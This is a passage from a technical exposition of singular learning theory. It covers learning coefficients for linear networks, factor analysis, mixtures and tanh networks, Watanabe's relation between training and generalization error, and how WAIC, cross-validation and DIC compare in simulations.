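The last step is to integrate exp(½Y²) over all directions. The result is random, but its distribution is the same for every n, so the expected free energy is ½ log n plus a constant, and the prior and the number of parameters affect only the constant. The expected generalization error is therefore ½ log(1 + 1/n), or about 1/(2n), regardless of the cone's width or number of parameters. Amari and colleagues obtained this value and found it rather surprising.

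They also calculated the error under Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Statisticians often choose this prior because it does not depend on how they parameterize the model. It gives equal weight to regions that are equally easy to tell apart with data. On the cone its density is proportional to |r|^(d−1), which is zero at the tip if d is greater than 1. The same integral now shrinks like n^(−d/2), so the generalization error is d/2n, as in a regular model. (Amari and colleagues write (d + 1)/2n because their cone has d + 1 parameters.)

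With 11 parameters and 200 observations, the Bayesian error is 0.0025 under the uniform prior and 0.0275 under Jeffreys' prior. The maximum likelihood error ranges from 0.0025 to 0.029 in the cases calculated earlier, depending on the width of the cone. So Bayesian prediction isn't automatically better than maximum likelihood in a singular model. On a narrow cone with c = 0.3, for example, the error under Jeffreys' prior is more than three times the maximum likelihood error of 0.0081.

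The error under the uniform prior is low because the prior is concentrated at the tip of the cone, where the truth lies in this example. The part of the cone within a distance r of the tip has a surface proportional to r^d, but the prior gives it a probability proportional to r, so the density per unit of surface is infinite at the tip. If the true mean were elsewhere on the cone, the model would be regular around it and the error would be d/2n again. Amari and colleagues therefore urge caution in choosing a prior. The same effect occurs in neural networks, where a smooth prior on the weights strongly favours functions that a smaller network could compute, because so many weight settings produce them. Amari and colleagues regard this as the reason Bayesian methods avoid overfitting in large networks.

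The model w³x has the same feature without any redundant parameters. A uniform prior on w gives λ = 1/6, so the generalization error is 1/(6n), a third of the maximum likelihood error. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to w², which is equivalent to a uniform prior on the slope, and raises λ to 1/2. The two priors cover the same set of functions and differ only in how much probability they place on slopes near zero.

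Watanabe notes that λ is at least d/2 in a singular model with Jeffreys' prior, whereas a prior that is positive on W₀ makes λ smaller than d/2 when the true distribution is realizable. Jeffreys' prior therefore removes the advantage that singular models have in Bayesian prediction. It is also hard to express beliefs about the data through a prior on the weights, because a single weight has no fixed meaning when many settings produce the same function. Watanabe therefore treats the prior as part of the model, judges it by how well it predicts, and recommends tuning its scale with criteria such as cross-validation.

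## The learning coefficient in particular models

With a smooth prior that is positive on W₀, the learning coefficient λ depends only on the model and the true distribution. Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for a few families of models and found upper bounds for others. λ is often far below d/2.

### Reduced rank regression

Reduced rank regression, y = BAx + noise, is a linear network with M inputs, H hidden units, N outputs and H(M + N) weights. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its learning coefficient in 2005 for a true matrix of any rank r. Their result has four cases, and the main one applies if H + r is at most M + N, and M and N differ by at most H − r:

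λ = [2(H + r)(M + N) − (H + r)² − (M − N)²]/8

If M + N + H + r is odd, λ is larger by 1/8. With 6 inputs and 6 outputs, the formula simplifies to (H + r)(24 − H − r)/8, plus 1/8 if H + r is odd.

| Width H | d/2 | λ, true rank 0 | λ, true rank 1 | λ, true rank 2 | λ, true rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 | 12 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 12 | 13.5 | 15 | 16 |
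| 6 | 36 | 13.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 |

When the true rank is 3, doubling the width from 3 to 6 doubles d/2 but raises λ only from 13.5 to 17. For 500 observations and widths of 3, 4, 5 and 6, Watanabe gives Bayes generalization errors λ/n of 0.027, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034. The regular formula d/2n would give 0.036, 0.048, 0.060 and 0.072.

Even at width 3, where every unit is useful, λ is below d/2. Inserting an invertible 3 × 3 matrix and its inverse between A and B leaves their product unchanged, so 9 of the 36 parameter directions are redundant. The other 27 behave as in a regular model, which gives λ = 27/2 = 13.5.

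A fourth unit adds 6 incoming and 6 outgoing weights, but most of them hardly matter. The three useful units already respond to three directions of the input space. If the new unit also responds to one of those directions, changes to the useful units' outgoing weights can cancel its effect. Three of its incoming weights (in suitable coordinates) are therefore free. Three of its outgoing weights are likewise free, because the useful units' outputs already cover three directions of the output space.

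That leaves three incoming weights a′ and three outgoing weights b′, which affect the error only through a term proportional to |a′|²|b′|². Each factor has a coefficient of 3/2 on its own, and the coefficient of the product is the smaller of the two, because the product is small when either a′ or b′ is near zero. So the fourth unit adds 12 weights but only 1.5 to λ, whereas 12 weights would add 6 in a regular model.

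Further spare units add even less to λ because they can also cancel against each other. In this model, λ is always half the difference between the dimensions of the parameter space and W₀. Going from three units to four adds 12 dimensions to the parameter space and 9 to W₀, and each of the next two units adds 12 and 10. As Kurumadani recalls, Watanabe proved that half the difference between the two dimensions is an upper bound on λ in general. The bound is not always exact, since for the two coins discussed earlier it is 1 and λ is ¾.

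λ never exceeds 18, however wide the linear network is, because the data only have to determine the 36 entries of the product BA. A network of width 6 can represent every 6 × 6 matrix, and so can an ordinary regression with 36 coefficients, which has λ = 18 for every true matrix. The network has λ = 18 if the true matrix has full rank, but 17 if its rank is 3 and 13.5 if it is zero. The two models contain the same functions, but a smooth prior on the network's weights puts more probability near low-rank matrices.

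### Factor analysis

Proving an exact value of λ usually requires a sequence of blow-ups, but proving an upper bound requires only a large enough region where the error is small. If each parameter wᵢ may deviate from its true value by about ε^(tᵢ), the region has a volume of about ε^(t₁ + … + t_d). If the error there is at most a constant times ε, then λ is at most t₁ + … + t_d. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) obtains such bounds by linear programming on the exponents of a polynomial, and proves an exact formula for nonnegative polynomials with two terms.

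The same kind of count explains the values for factor analysis, which attributes the correlations among p measurements, such as test scores, to k hidden factors. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors plus independent noise with its own variance. The weights are called loadings, so the model has pk loadings and p noise variances. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, derive

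λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4

for a typical true distribution with r factors, where r is at most k.

A two-factor model of five test scores has 15 parameters, so d/2 is 7.5, but its learning coefficient λ is 5 if the true distribution has no factors, 6 if it has one, and 7 if it has two.

| True factors | Parameters with exponent ½ | Parameters with exponent ¼ | Redundant parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
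| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

If there are no true factors, the scores are uncorrelated. The model's covariance between two scores is a sum of products of their loadings, and this must be within about √ε of zero, so loadings of size ε^(1/4) are small enough. The five noise variances, adjusted for the loadings, must be accurate to √ε. With ten loadings and five variances, the exponents sum to 10 × ¼ + 5 × ½ = 5.

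If there is one true factor, its five loadings must also be accurate to √ε. One parameter is redundant because rotating the two factors into each other leaves the distribution unchanged. The remaining four loadings each have an exponent of ¼. If there are two true factors, every parameter except the redundant one has an exponent of ½.

The formula holds only when k is sufficiently far below p. With three measurements, two factors in the model and one true factor, it gives 3.5, but a separate calculation by Drton and colleagues gives 3. The lower value must be right, because a 3 × 3 covariance matrix has only six distinct entries and λ cannot exceed half that number.

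The word "typical" is also needed because the number of true factors does not always determine λ. In the model with one factor and five scores, λ is 5 if at least three scores depend on the factor, 4.5 if exactly one pair of scores is correlated, and 3.75 if no scores are correlated.

### Mixtures and hidden Markov models

For the three-parameter mixture of two normal distributions with known variance 1, λ is known exactly. If the true distribution has two distinct components, λ is 3/2, as in a regular model. If it is a single normal distribution, λ is 3/4. The overall mean contributes 1/2, the distance between the components contributes 1/4 because its effect is second-order, and the mixing proportion contributes nothing because it is free to vary.

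Drton and Plummer (2013) checked both values by simulation in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. They generated 200 data sets at each of six sample sizes from 50 to 100. For each data set, they averaged the likelihood over the prior and divided it by the likelihood under the true distribution. Twice the logarithm of this ratio should fall by 2λ whenever log n rises by 1.

With 40% of the population centered at −2 and 60% at 2, the slope was −2.98, compared with a theoretical value of −3. With standard normal data, it was −1.62, compared with a theoretical value of −1.5. The range of sample sizes is narrow, but the difference between the slopes for the two distributions is clear. When Drton and Plummer wrote, the literature had not yet explicitly covered normal mixtures with unknown variances.

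Watanabe also lists hidden Markov models among those whose learning coefficients have been studied. An upper bound on their coefficients is much easier to obtain than an exact value. Suppose the data are many independent sequences of equal length, and the model has five states and four possible symbols, although three states would be enough. The model has 4 free starting probabilities, 20 free transition probabilities and 15 free symbol probabilities, so d/2 is 19.5.

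If the surplus states never occur, their 8 outgoing transition probabilities and 6 symbol probabilities can take any value. The remaining 25 parameters each have an exponent of ½, so λ is at most 12.5. It could be lower, because the surplus states could also duplicate useful ones.

### Networks with one hidden layer

In a nonlinear network, λ can be much smaller still. Take one input, one output, a true function of zero and four tanh units without biases:

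f(x) = Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx) = S₁x − S₃x³/3 + …, where Sₘ = Σ aᵢbᵢᵐ

The error is of order ε or less if every Sₘ is of order √ε or less. If all four incoming weights are of size ε^(1/6), S₃ and all the later sums are small enough. Only S₁, which is of size ε^(1/6), still has to shrink by a factor of ε^(1/3), which imposes a single condition on the outgoing weights. The region that meets these conditions has a volume of about ε^(4/6) × ε^(1/3) = ε, so λ is at most 1, compared with the regular value d/2 = 4. Making all the incoming weights as small as √ε would give only a bound of 2.

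*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) proves upper bounds on the local learning coefficient for networks with an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer. The bounds hold for any number of inputs and outputs and for any activation function that is analytic and zero at zero. Kurumadani describes the bound as a shopping problem.

With one input and one output, the bound depends on the number of spare units and the powers of x in the activation's Taylor series. The calculation assigns spare units to these powers from lowest to highest, and each power uses as many units as its exponent. Each power adds ½ to the bound, or a proportional part of ½ if too few units remain to cover it. For tanh the exponents are 1, 3, 5 and so on, so four units cover two powers, nine cover three, and 100 cover ten. The bounds are 1, 1.5 and 5, whereas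 d/2 is 4, 9 and 100.

If the true function needs some of the units, a few spare units can add less to λ by copying a useful unit than by having weights near zero. A small difference between the incoming weights of a spare unit and the unit it copies has only a second-order effect, as in a mixture. One spare unit then adds ¼ to λ, compared with ½ if its weights are near zero. A network with three units has λ = 2.25 if the true function needs two of them. With one output, copying adds no more to λ than near-zero weights do for up to nine spare tanh units.

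For tanh networks with one input, these bounds match the exact values that Aoyagi derived in 2009. With several inputs, nobody knows in general how close the bounds are to the exact values. For two inputs, one output and ten tanh units, λ is at most 3.6 when the true function is zero, while d/2 is 15.

For linear networks, Kurumadani's bound can be substantially larger than the exact value. With 6 inputs, 6 hidden units, 6 outputs and a true matrix of zero, the bound is 18 and the exact value is 13.5. The proof covers only those directions of the incoming weights in which a certain matrix has full rank, and the other directions can contain more volume.

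Kurumadani also leaves open what happens in deeper nonlinear networks, and in networks with polynomial activations when representing the truth requires hidden units. His theorem does not cover ReLU because ReLU is not analytic. He credits Aoyagi with finding exact values for deep linear networks and, in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), the learning coefficient for ReLU.

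With polynomial activations, λ can depend strongly on the true function. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* considers the function b(ax)^k, a network with one hidden unit that raises its input to the power k. λ is ½ if the true function is any nonzero multiple of x^k, but 1/(2k) if the true function is zero, because a then only has to be within about ε^(1/(2k)) of zero. With k = 5, the two values are 0.5 and 0.1.

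The note also proves that some singularities leave λ unchanged. For example, λ is 4 both at the singular point of Graziani's network of squaring units and at a typical point. The posterior concentrates near the equivalent weights, and the model looks regular near any one of them. In such a case, λ is lower only if the rank of the first derivatives drops.

### Why λ cannot replace d/2 in a formula like AIC

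In a regular model, λ is d/2 for every true distribution, so Akaike could use the number of parameters without knowing the truth. In a singular model, λ depends on the true distribution. For a network with one input, one output and 100 tanh units, λ is 5 if the true function is zero and 100 if the true function needs all 100 units. For the linear network of width 6, λ ranges from 13.5 to 18. An analyst who wants to use λ in a criterion for choosing the number of units would therefore need to know how many are necessary first. Drton and Plummer call this a paradox of circular reasoning.

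Drton and Plummer explain why one cannot find the true λ by fitting the model, treating the fitted distribution as the truth and looking up its λ. The likelihood changes continuously with the distribution, but λ jumps. Suppose the true matrix has rank 3 and an analyst fits a linear network of width 6. Because of noise, the fitted matrix has rank 6 in practically every data set, so the analyst would get λ = 18 instead of the correct 17. More data bring the fitted matrix closer to the true one but do not lower its rank. If the true matrix is zero, the analyst would still get 18, although the correct value is 13.5.

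An upper bound on the learning coefficient limits the Bayes generalization error for large n, but comparing two models by their bounds could give the wrong result if the bound is tight for one and loose for the other.

Drton and Plummer's criterion, sBIC, calculates the penalty for each smaller model that might contain the truth and averages the results with weights that depend on the data, instead of choosing a single truth. It requires a table of learning coefficients for all the candidate models, and it approximates the free energy, not the generalization error.

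One can also estimate λ from the data without a table. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports an estimate of 6.33 for a reduced rank regression with 3 inputs, 4 outputs, width 3 and true rank 3. The exact value is 6, and d/2 is 10.5.

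## A relation between training and generalization error that holds for singular models

The learning coefficient λ determines the Bayes generalization error, but calculating λ requires knowing the true distribution. Watanabe found that the generalization error can be estimated without λ, because the gap between training and generalization error equals, on average, a quantity that depends only on the training data and the posterior. This holds for both regular and singular models.

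### The four errors and their limits

The relation links the errors of Bayes and Gibbs prediction. Let ⟨ ⟩ stand for an average over the posterior, and let the subscript n again mark an error on the training data. The two Bayes errors are

B = E[log q(X) − log ⟨p(X|w)⟩] on new data

Bₙ = (1/n) Σ [log q(Xᵢ) − log ⟨p(Xᵢ|w)⟩] on the training data

and the two Gibbs errors are G = ⟨K(w)⟩ on new data and Gₙ = ⟨Kₙ(w)⟩ on the training data.

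All four errors vary from one data set to the next, because the posterior does. Watanabe proves that n times each error converges to a random variable with a finite mean, and that the four means depend on only two numbers. One is λ. The other comes from the functional variance

V = Σ Var[log p(Xᵢ|w)]

where the variance is over the posterior. Different draws from the posterior give a training point somewhat different log probabilities, and V adds up the variances of these log probabilities over all n training points. Each variance is of order 1/n, so V neither grows nor vanishes as n increases. Half of its limiting average is the singular fluctuation ν.

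| Error | Average, times n | In a regular model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization error B | λ | d/2 |
| Bayes training error Bₙ | λ − 2ν | −d/2 |
| Gibbs generalization error G | λ + ν | d |
| Gibbs training error Gₙ | λ − ν | 0 |

In a regular model, λ and ν both equal d/2, and the last column repeats the classical values. In a singular model, λ and ν usually differ, so the Bayes training error is no longer the negative of the Bayes generalization error. The gap is 2ν/n for Bayes and Gibbs prediction alike, and ν/n is also the average difference between the two training errors. Therefore, up to terms smaller than 1/n,

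average of B − Bₙ = 2 × average of (Gₙ − Bₙ)

average of G − Gₙ = 2 × average of (Gₙ − Bₙ)

Neither λ nor ν appears in these two equations, and the right-hand sides contain only training errors. The equations hold for any true distribution, model, prior and singularity that meet Watanabe's assumptions, which include a bounded parameter set and an analytic log density ratio. He calls them equations of states, a term from physics, because of this generality, which also means they give no information about the singularities.

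### Two examples of ν

Fewer exact values are known for ν than for λ. Yamada and Watanabe (2018) obtained the first ones for singular models in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*. One of their examples is the regression function ax² + b tanh(cx) with a true function of zero. Its error lies between two constant multiples of a² + (bc)², so the data determine a and the product bc but not b and c separately. They prove that λ = ν = 1 for this model. The Bayes generalization and training errors are therefore 1/n and −1/n, as in a regular model with two parameters, although this model has three.

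The theorem requires the error to behave like a sum of squares of such products, with no parameter in more than one product. The function ax + b tanh(cx), a small change to the example, violates this condition. When c is small, the second term is nearly bcx, which has the same form as the first, so the error behaves like (a + bc)² + b²c⁶. The rules for sums and products still give λ = ½ + 1/6 = 2/3, but the theorem no longer gives ν.

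Yamada and Watanabe conjecture that λ and ν differ in general. λ and ν do differ in the model w³x with a true slope of zero, a flat prior on w, and standard normal inputs and noise. If s is the slope w³ times √n and Z is the estimated slope times √n, then for large n the posterior density of s is proportional to |s|^(−2/3) exp(−½s² + Zs). Numerical integration gives the following values.

| Quantity, times n except for V | Data set with Z = 0 | Data set with Z = 2 | Average over data sets |
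|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization error | 0 | 0.860 | 0.167 |
| Bayes training error | 0 | −1.763 | −0.391 |
| Gibbs generalization error | 0.167 | 1.478 | 0.445 |
| Gibbs training error | 0.167 | −1.145 | −0.112 |
| Functional variance V | 0.333 | 1.236 | 0.557 |
| Bayes training error + V | 0.333 | −0.527 | 0.167 |

Here λ is 1/6 and ν is about 0.28. The average gap between the Bayes errors is 0.557/n, compared with 1/n for maximum likelihood.

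V matches the gap only on average. In the data set with Z = 2, the gap is 2.62/n and V/n is less than half of that. By contrast, the two Gibbs errors add up to 0.333/n, or 2λ/n, in every column.

### Why the relation holds

The proof starts from the limiting posterior. Resolution of singularities turned the posterior weight into t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ(u)), where t is nK, u is a position on the resolved set of true parameters, and ξ is a Gaussian random field that represents the noise in the data. The training error of a single parameter is (t − √t ξ)/n. For large n, the Gibbs errors are therefore

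nG = ⟨t⟩ and nGₙ = ⟨t − √t ξ(u)⟩

The first step is an integration by parts in t. The derivative of t^λ exp(−t + √t ξ) with respect to t is

(λ − t + ½√t ξ) × t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ)

The function t^λ exp(−t + √t ξ) is zero at t = 0 and tends to zero as t goes to infinity, so the integral of its derivative is zero. Since the second factor is the posterior weight, this means that ⟨λ − t + ½√t ξ⟩ = 0. Doubling and rearranging gives

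⟨t⟩ + ⟨t − √t ξ⟩ = 2λ

The left side is n(G + Gₙ). The derivation doesn't average over data sets, so the sum of the two Gibbs errors approaches 2λ/n in each data set.

What remains is the gap between the Gibbs errors, ⟨√t ξ⟩/n. It measures how strongly the posterior favours parameters that happen to fit the noise. Its average follows from a second integration by parts, this time over the noise. For a standard normal variable g and a smooth function F that does not grow too fast,

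E[g F(g)] = E[F′(g)]

This step is easiest to follow in a regression with standard normal noise, which Watanabe (2018), in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, treats separately. Let εᵢ be the noise in the i-th training output and f(xᵢ, w) the model's value at that input. The noise enters the posterior through the factor exp(εᵢ f(xᵢ, w)), so the derivative of the posterior mean ⟨f(xᵢ, w)⟩ with respect to εᵢ is the posterior variance of f(xᵢ, w). If one training output were higher by 0.1 and the posterior variance there were 0.05, the fitted value at that input would rise by about 0.005. Applying the identity to every training point gives

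E[Σ εᵢ ⟨f(xᵢ, w)⟩] = E[Σ Var f(xᵢ, w)]

The left side measures how much of the noise the fit has absorbed. Divided by n, it is the amount by which this absorption lowers the training loss. The right side is the expected functional variance to leading order, since log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w) varies over the posterior mainly through the term εᵢ f(xᵢ, w), and εᵢ² averages 1. The equation is exact for every n, whether the posterior is a single peak, a ridge or a cross.

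For other models, Watanabe applies the same identity to the field ξ and finds that the average of ⟨√t ξ⟩ is 2ν, the limiting expected value of V. The Gibbs generalization and training errors have a sum of 2λ/n and an average gap of 2ν/n, so their averages are (λ + ν)/n and (λ − ν)/n, respectively.

As in a regular model, averaging the distributions lowers the loss at each point by half the posterior variance of its log probability. This lowers the training loss by V/2n, which averages ν/n, and lowers the loss on new data by the same amount to leading order. Subtracting ν/n from the two Gibbs averages gives λ/n for the Bayes generalization error and (λ − 2ν)/n for the Bayes training error. This completes the derivation of the first formula, which the free energy argument had left incomplete.

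None of these steps requires a single true parameter, an invertible Fisher information matrix or a quadratic approximation. Much of Watanabe's full proof is devoted to showing that the averages converge along with the distributions, which is not guaranteed even in a regular model, as the coin example showed.

The relation also extends to posteriors in which the likelihood has a power β, as in WBIC. The averages of the Bayes errors, times n, are then

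(λ − ν)/β + ν for generalization and (λ − ν)/β − ν for training

where ν is now β/2 times the limiting expected V and can depend on β. Raising β concentrates the posterior on the parameters that fit best, and maximum likelihood formally corresponds to an infinite β. The first term then disappears and leaves ν and −ν, the mirror images found earlier for maximum likelihood at a cone point. So the two errors are symmetric for maximum likelihood but usually not for an ordinary Bayesian posterior, and in either case the gap is 2ν/n with the appropriate ν.

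### The widely applicable information criterion

The gap equals the expected value of V/n, and V contains nothing unknown. Adding V/n to the training loss therefore gives an estimate of the generalization loss, the widely applicable information criterion:

WAIC = −(1/n) Σ log ⟨p(Xᵢ|w)⟩ + V/n

The expected value of the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) equals the expected Bayes generalization loss up to terms smaller than 1/n. To compute WAIC, an analyst draws a few thousand parameter vectors from the posterior and records the log probability that each one gives to each training point. For each training point, the analyst then computes the logarithm of the average probability and the variance of the log probabilities across the draws.

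In a regular model that contains the true distribution, V tends to d, so WAIC and AIC agree for large n. In a singular model, V takes the place of the parameter count but varies with the data, and its average depends on the true distribution and the prior. The analyst can use WAIC without knowing whether the true distribution lies at a singularity.

WAIC is closely related to leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one observation, forms the posterior from the others, computes the loss on the removed observation, and repeats this for each of the n observations. The average loss has the same expected value as the generalization loss with n − 1 observations, in both regular and singular models. It can be computed from the full-data posterior, without forming n separate posteriors. Removing Xᵢ divides the full-data posterior by p(Xᵢ|w), up to normalization, so the loss on Xᵢ is log ⟨1/p(Xᵢ|w)⟩,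 where ⟨·⟩ is the average over the full-data posterior (Watanabe, 2022, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*).

A short expansion shows why the two criteria nearly coincide. For one training point, let μ and v be the posterior mean and variance of its log probability, and let κ₃ and κ₄ be the third and fourth cumulants, which describe how the distribution departs from a normal one. Then

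training loss = −log ⟨p⟩ ≈ −μ − v/2 − κ₃/6 − κ₄/24

cross-validation loss = log ⟨1/p⟩ ≈ −μ + v/2 − κ₃/6 + κ₄/24

The cross-validation loss exceeds the training loss by v + κ₄/12. WAIC adds only v to the training loss, so it falls short of cross-validation by κ₄/12. Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proves that this remainder is of order 1/n² for an ordinary posterior, whereas the correction v is of order 1/n. The two criteria therefore agree in each data set, not only on average.

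In practice, WAIC and cross-validation can still differ. A single influential observation can make the cross-validation average of 1/p(Xᵢ|w) unstable, because a few draws that give that observation a very low probability dominate the result. Software usually smooths the largest weights to reduce this problem. WAIC relies on a large sample, according to Watanabe's 2024 review. The review also says that in regression, cross-validation requires the inputs to be independent of one another, whereas an information criterion only requires the outputs to be independent given the inputs.

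### Two simulations

Watanabe tested these results on a tanh network with three inputs, three hidden units, three outputs and 18 weights. The true function needed only one hidden unit. He generated 100 data sets of 200 observations each, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. For each data set, he drew 2,000 networks from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits regions of the parameter space in proportion to their posterior probability. The table gives errors, which are the criteria minus the loss of the true distribution.

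| Quantity | Average over 100 data sets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization error | 0.0264 | 0.0120 |
| Bayes training error | −0.0511 | 0.0165 |
| WAIC | 0.0278 | 0.0134 |
| Cross-validation | 0.0298 | 0.0137 |

Adding the classical gap of 0.09 to the measured training error gives 0.0389, which is 47% higher than the actual generalization error. Chance is unlikely to explain this discrepancy, because the variation between data sets implies a standard error of about 0.003 for the comparison. WAIC was 5% too high, well within its standard error.

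From the same runs, Watanabe estimated λ as about 5.6 and ν as about 7.9, where the classical value of both is 9. The singularities therefore lowered the generalization error more than the gap. Replacing the parameter count of 18 in AIC with 2λ, or 11.2, would add 0.056 to the training error and give a generalization error estimate of 0.005, which is far too low. Knowing the learning coefficient λ exactly would not be enough to calculate the gap, because the gap depends on ν.

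The second simulation used reduced rank regression with 6 inputs, 6 outputs and a true matrix of rank 3. Watanabe generated 25 data sets of 500 observations and fitted networks of different widths. The table lists his measurements next to the theoretical errors given earlier.

| Width | Theory, λ/n | Measured generalization error | WAIC | Standard deviation of the error | Standard deviation of WAIC |
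|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0270 | 0.0284 | 0.0251 | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | 0.0300 | 0.0308 | 0.0272 | 0.0077 | 0.0082 |
| 5 | 0.0320 | 0.0330 | 0.0302 | 0.0084 | 0.0087 |
| 6 | 0.0340 | 0.0350 | 0.0314 | 0.0088 | 0.0098 |

The measured errors are 3 to 5% above the theoretical ones, and WAIC is 9 to 12% below the measured error at every width. With 25 data sets, each of these differences is about one standard error, so the simulation cannot show whether WAIC has a small bias at this sample size. WAIC's averages put the four widths in the right order. Networks of width 1 and 2 cannot represent the true matrix, and their errors were 6.2 and 3.0. Their WAIC values were nearly the same as these errors, so they were easy to rule out.

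### Why the deviance information criterion fails

Before WAIC, many Bayesian statisticians used the deviance information criterion (DIC), which David Spiegelhalter and colleagues introduced in 2002. In the form that Watanabe tested, it adds to the Bayes training loss

2 × (⟨Lₙ(w)⟩ − Lₙ(⟨w⟩))

The bracket is the average loss of the posterior draws minus the loss at the average parameter ⟨w⟩. In a regular model, ⟨w⟩ is close to the maximum likelihood estimate and the draws scatter around it, so the bracket is d/2n on average and the whole correction is d/n.

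In a singular model, the average of many good parameters can be a bad parameter. Suppose the true function is 2 tanh(3x) and the model is a tanh(bx). The parameters (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give the true function, and under a symmetric prior the posterior has the same weight near each. Their average is (0, 0), which gives the zero function. With standard normal inputs and noise, the zero function has an error of about 1.5. The correction in DIC is about −3 for any number of observations n, whereas for a regular model with two parameters it should be 2/n. A sampler that stayed near one of the two parameters would hide the problem, so the value of DIC can depend on how well the sampler explores the posterior.

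In the test with the tanh network, the error was 0.0264, but DIC's estimates of it averaged −35.1, with a standard deviation of 19.1 across data sets. The estimates were so large in magnitude because the noise was small, which makes the error of a wrong function very large.

A later version of DIC avoids the average parameter. Its correction is 2/n times the posterior variance of the total log likelihood, Σ log p(Xᵢ|w). This looks similar to WAIC's correction, but the variance of a sum also includes the covariances between its terms, whereas V is the sum of the separate variances. In a regular model that contains the truth, V tends to d and the variance of the total tends to d/2, so doubling the latter makes the two corrections equal. In a singular model there is no such fixed ratio. The later version averaged 0.0415 in the tanh test, which is 57% too high. (The two variances are easy to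 confuse. Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, derives a physical interpretation of ν by equating them, and this fails even in a regular model.)

WAIC and cross-validation use only the probabilities of the data under the posterior draws, never an average of the parameters, so renaming the parameters doesn't change their values. *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC* (2026) considers this particularly important for latent-variable models, whose posteriors often have several separate peaks. It also notes the disadvantage that both criteria need a likelihood that factors across observations.

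### Right on average, wrong in opposite directions

WAIC estimates the generalization error without bias for large n, but it tends to be low for data sets where the actual error is high. Across the 100 data sets in the tanh test, the correlation with the actual generalization error was −0.873 for WAIC and −0.854 for cross-validation.

The theory predicts this. In each data set, the two Gibbs errors add up to 2λ/n. The Bayes training error is lower than the Gibbs training error by V/2n, and the Bayes generalization error is lower than the Gibbs one by nearly the same amount. Therefore, up to terms smaller than 1/n,

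B + (Bₙ + V/n) = 2λ/n

The term in brackets is WAIC minus the loss of the true distribution on the training data. The sum on the left is not random, so any data set that raises the generalization error lowers this difference by the same amount. In the tanh test at n = 200, this was only roughly true. The sum of the generalization error and the cross-validation error had a standard deviation of 0.0071, compared with 0.018 if the two had been uncorrelated.

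Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, suspects that many statisticians are unaware of this weakness and writes that nobody has yet explained it intuitively. In the model w³x, however, we can see how it arises. If Z = 0, the noise has no apparent slope. The Bayes prediction is exactly right, but WAIC still adds a correction and estimates the error as 0.333/n. If Z = 2, the noise resembles a positive slope. The posterior moves toward it, which raises the actual error to 0.860/n and lowers the training error to −1.763/n. V also increases, but not by enough, and WAIC estimates the error as −0.527/n.

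For a single data set, WAIC is therefore a poor guide to whether the posterior is better or worse than usual. In the tanh test, the difference between WAIC and the actual error had a standard deviation of about 0.025, nearly as large as the average error. Adding the constant 2ν/n to the training error would not have helped, even if ν were known. Watanabe points out that this estimate would have had a standard deviation of 0.0165, compared with 0.0134 for WAIC.

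The same equation implies that when two models both contain the truth, the lower one model's WAIC is relative to the other's in a particular data set, the higher its relative error actually is. The linear networks of width 3 and width 4 have λ of 13.5 and 15, so with 500 observations the narrower network's error and WAIC are both lower by 0.003 on average. In a data set where its WAIC is lower by 0.008, however, the equation implies that its actual error is higher by 0.002. Choosing the model with the lower WAIC still reduces error on average if one of the models is too small, because that model's excess error then outweighs these fluctuations. For example, width 2 was worse than width 3 by about 3.0, and fluctuations are unlikely to hide a difference that large in any data set.

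Watanabe proposes an adjusted cross-validation to reduce the problem. It splits the data into two parts of n₁ and n₂ observations and forms the posterior from the first part only. It then averages two losses, weighted by the sizes of the parts. The first is the leave-one-out loss within the first part, which tends to be low when this posterior predicts badly. The second is the ordinary loss on the second part, which tends to be high when the posterior predicts badly. With two equal parts, these tendencies cancel to leading order, although the second loss still contains its own sampling noise. However, the result estimates the generalization loss after only n₁ observations. With equal parts and a realizable truth, the expected error is then 2λ/n, twice that of a posterior formed from all the data.

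## When the truth is near a singularity, outside the model, or the data are few

The singular parameters of a tanh network have zero volume in the space of all parameters. They mostly represent functions that a smaller network could compute, and hardly any real process is exactly a small network plus noise. For almost every truth, then, the Fisher information matrix is invertible at the true parameter, and one could object that the classical theory should hold after all. (The objection extends to ReLU networks. Their Fisher information matrix is singular nearly everywhere, but usually only because of rescaling, which just lowers the number of parameters to count.)

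The objection is right that the gap between training and generalization error approaches d/n as n grows, if the truth is fixed and lies off the singular set. Amari and colleagues accept this, provided that the truth is "sufficiently separated" from the singularity. The separation required depends on n, because we cannot reliably distinguish two distributions from n observations if they differ by much less than 1/√n.

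### A weak hidden unit

Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, therefore let the truth move toward the singularity as n grows, at a distance proportional to 1/√n. Statisticians use the same device to compare the power of tests. The model is a single linear hidden unit with N inputs,

f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + … + b_N x_N)

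with independent inputs of variance 1 and standard normal noise. The data depend only on the N products wⱼ = abⱼ, so the regular theory predicts a Bayes generalization error of N/2n and a gap of N/n. If the true function is zero, the Bayes generalization error is 1/2n for any N.

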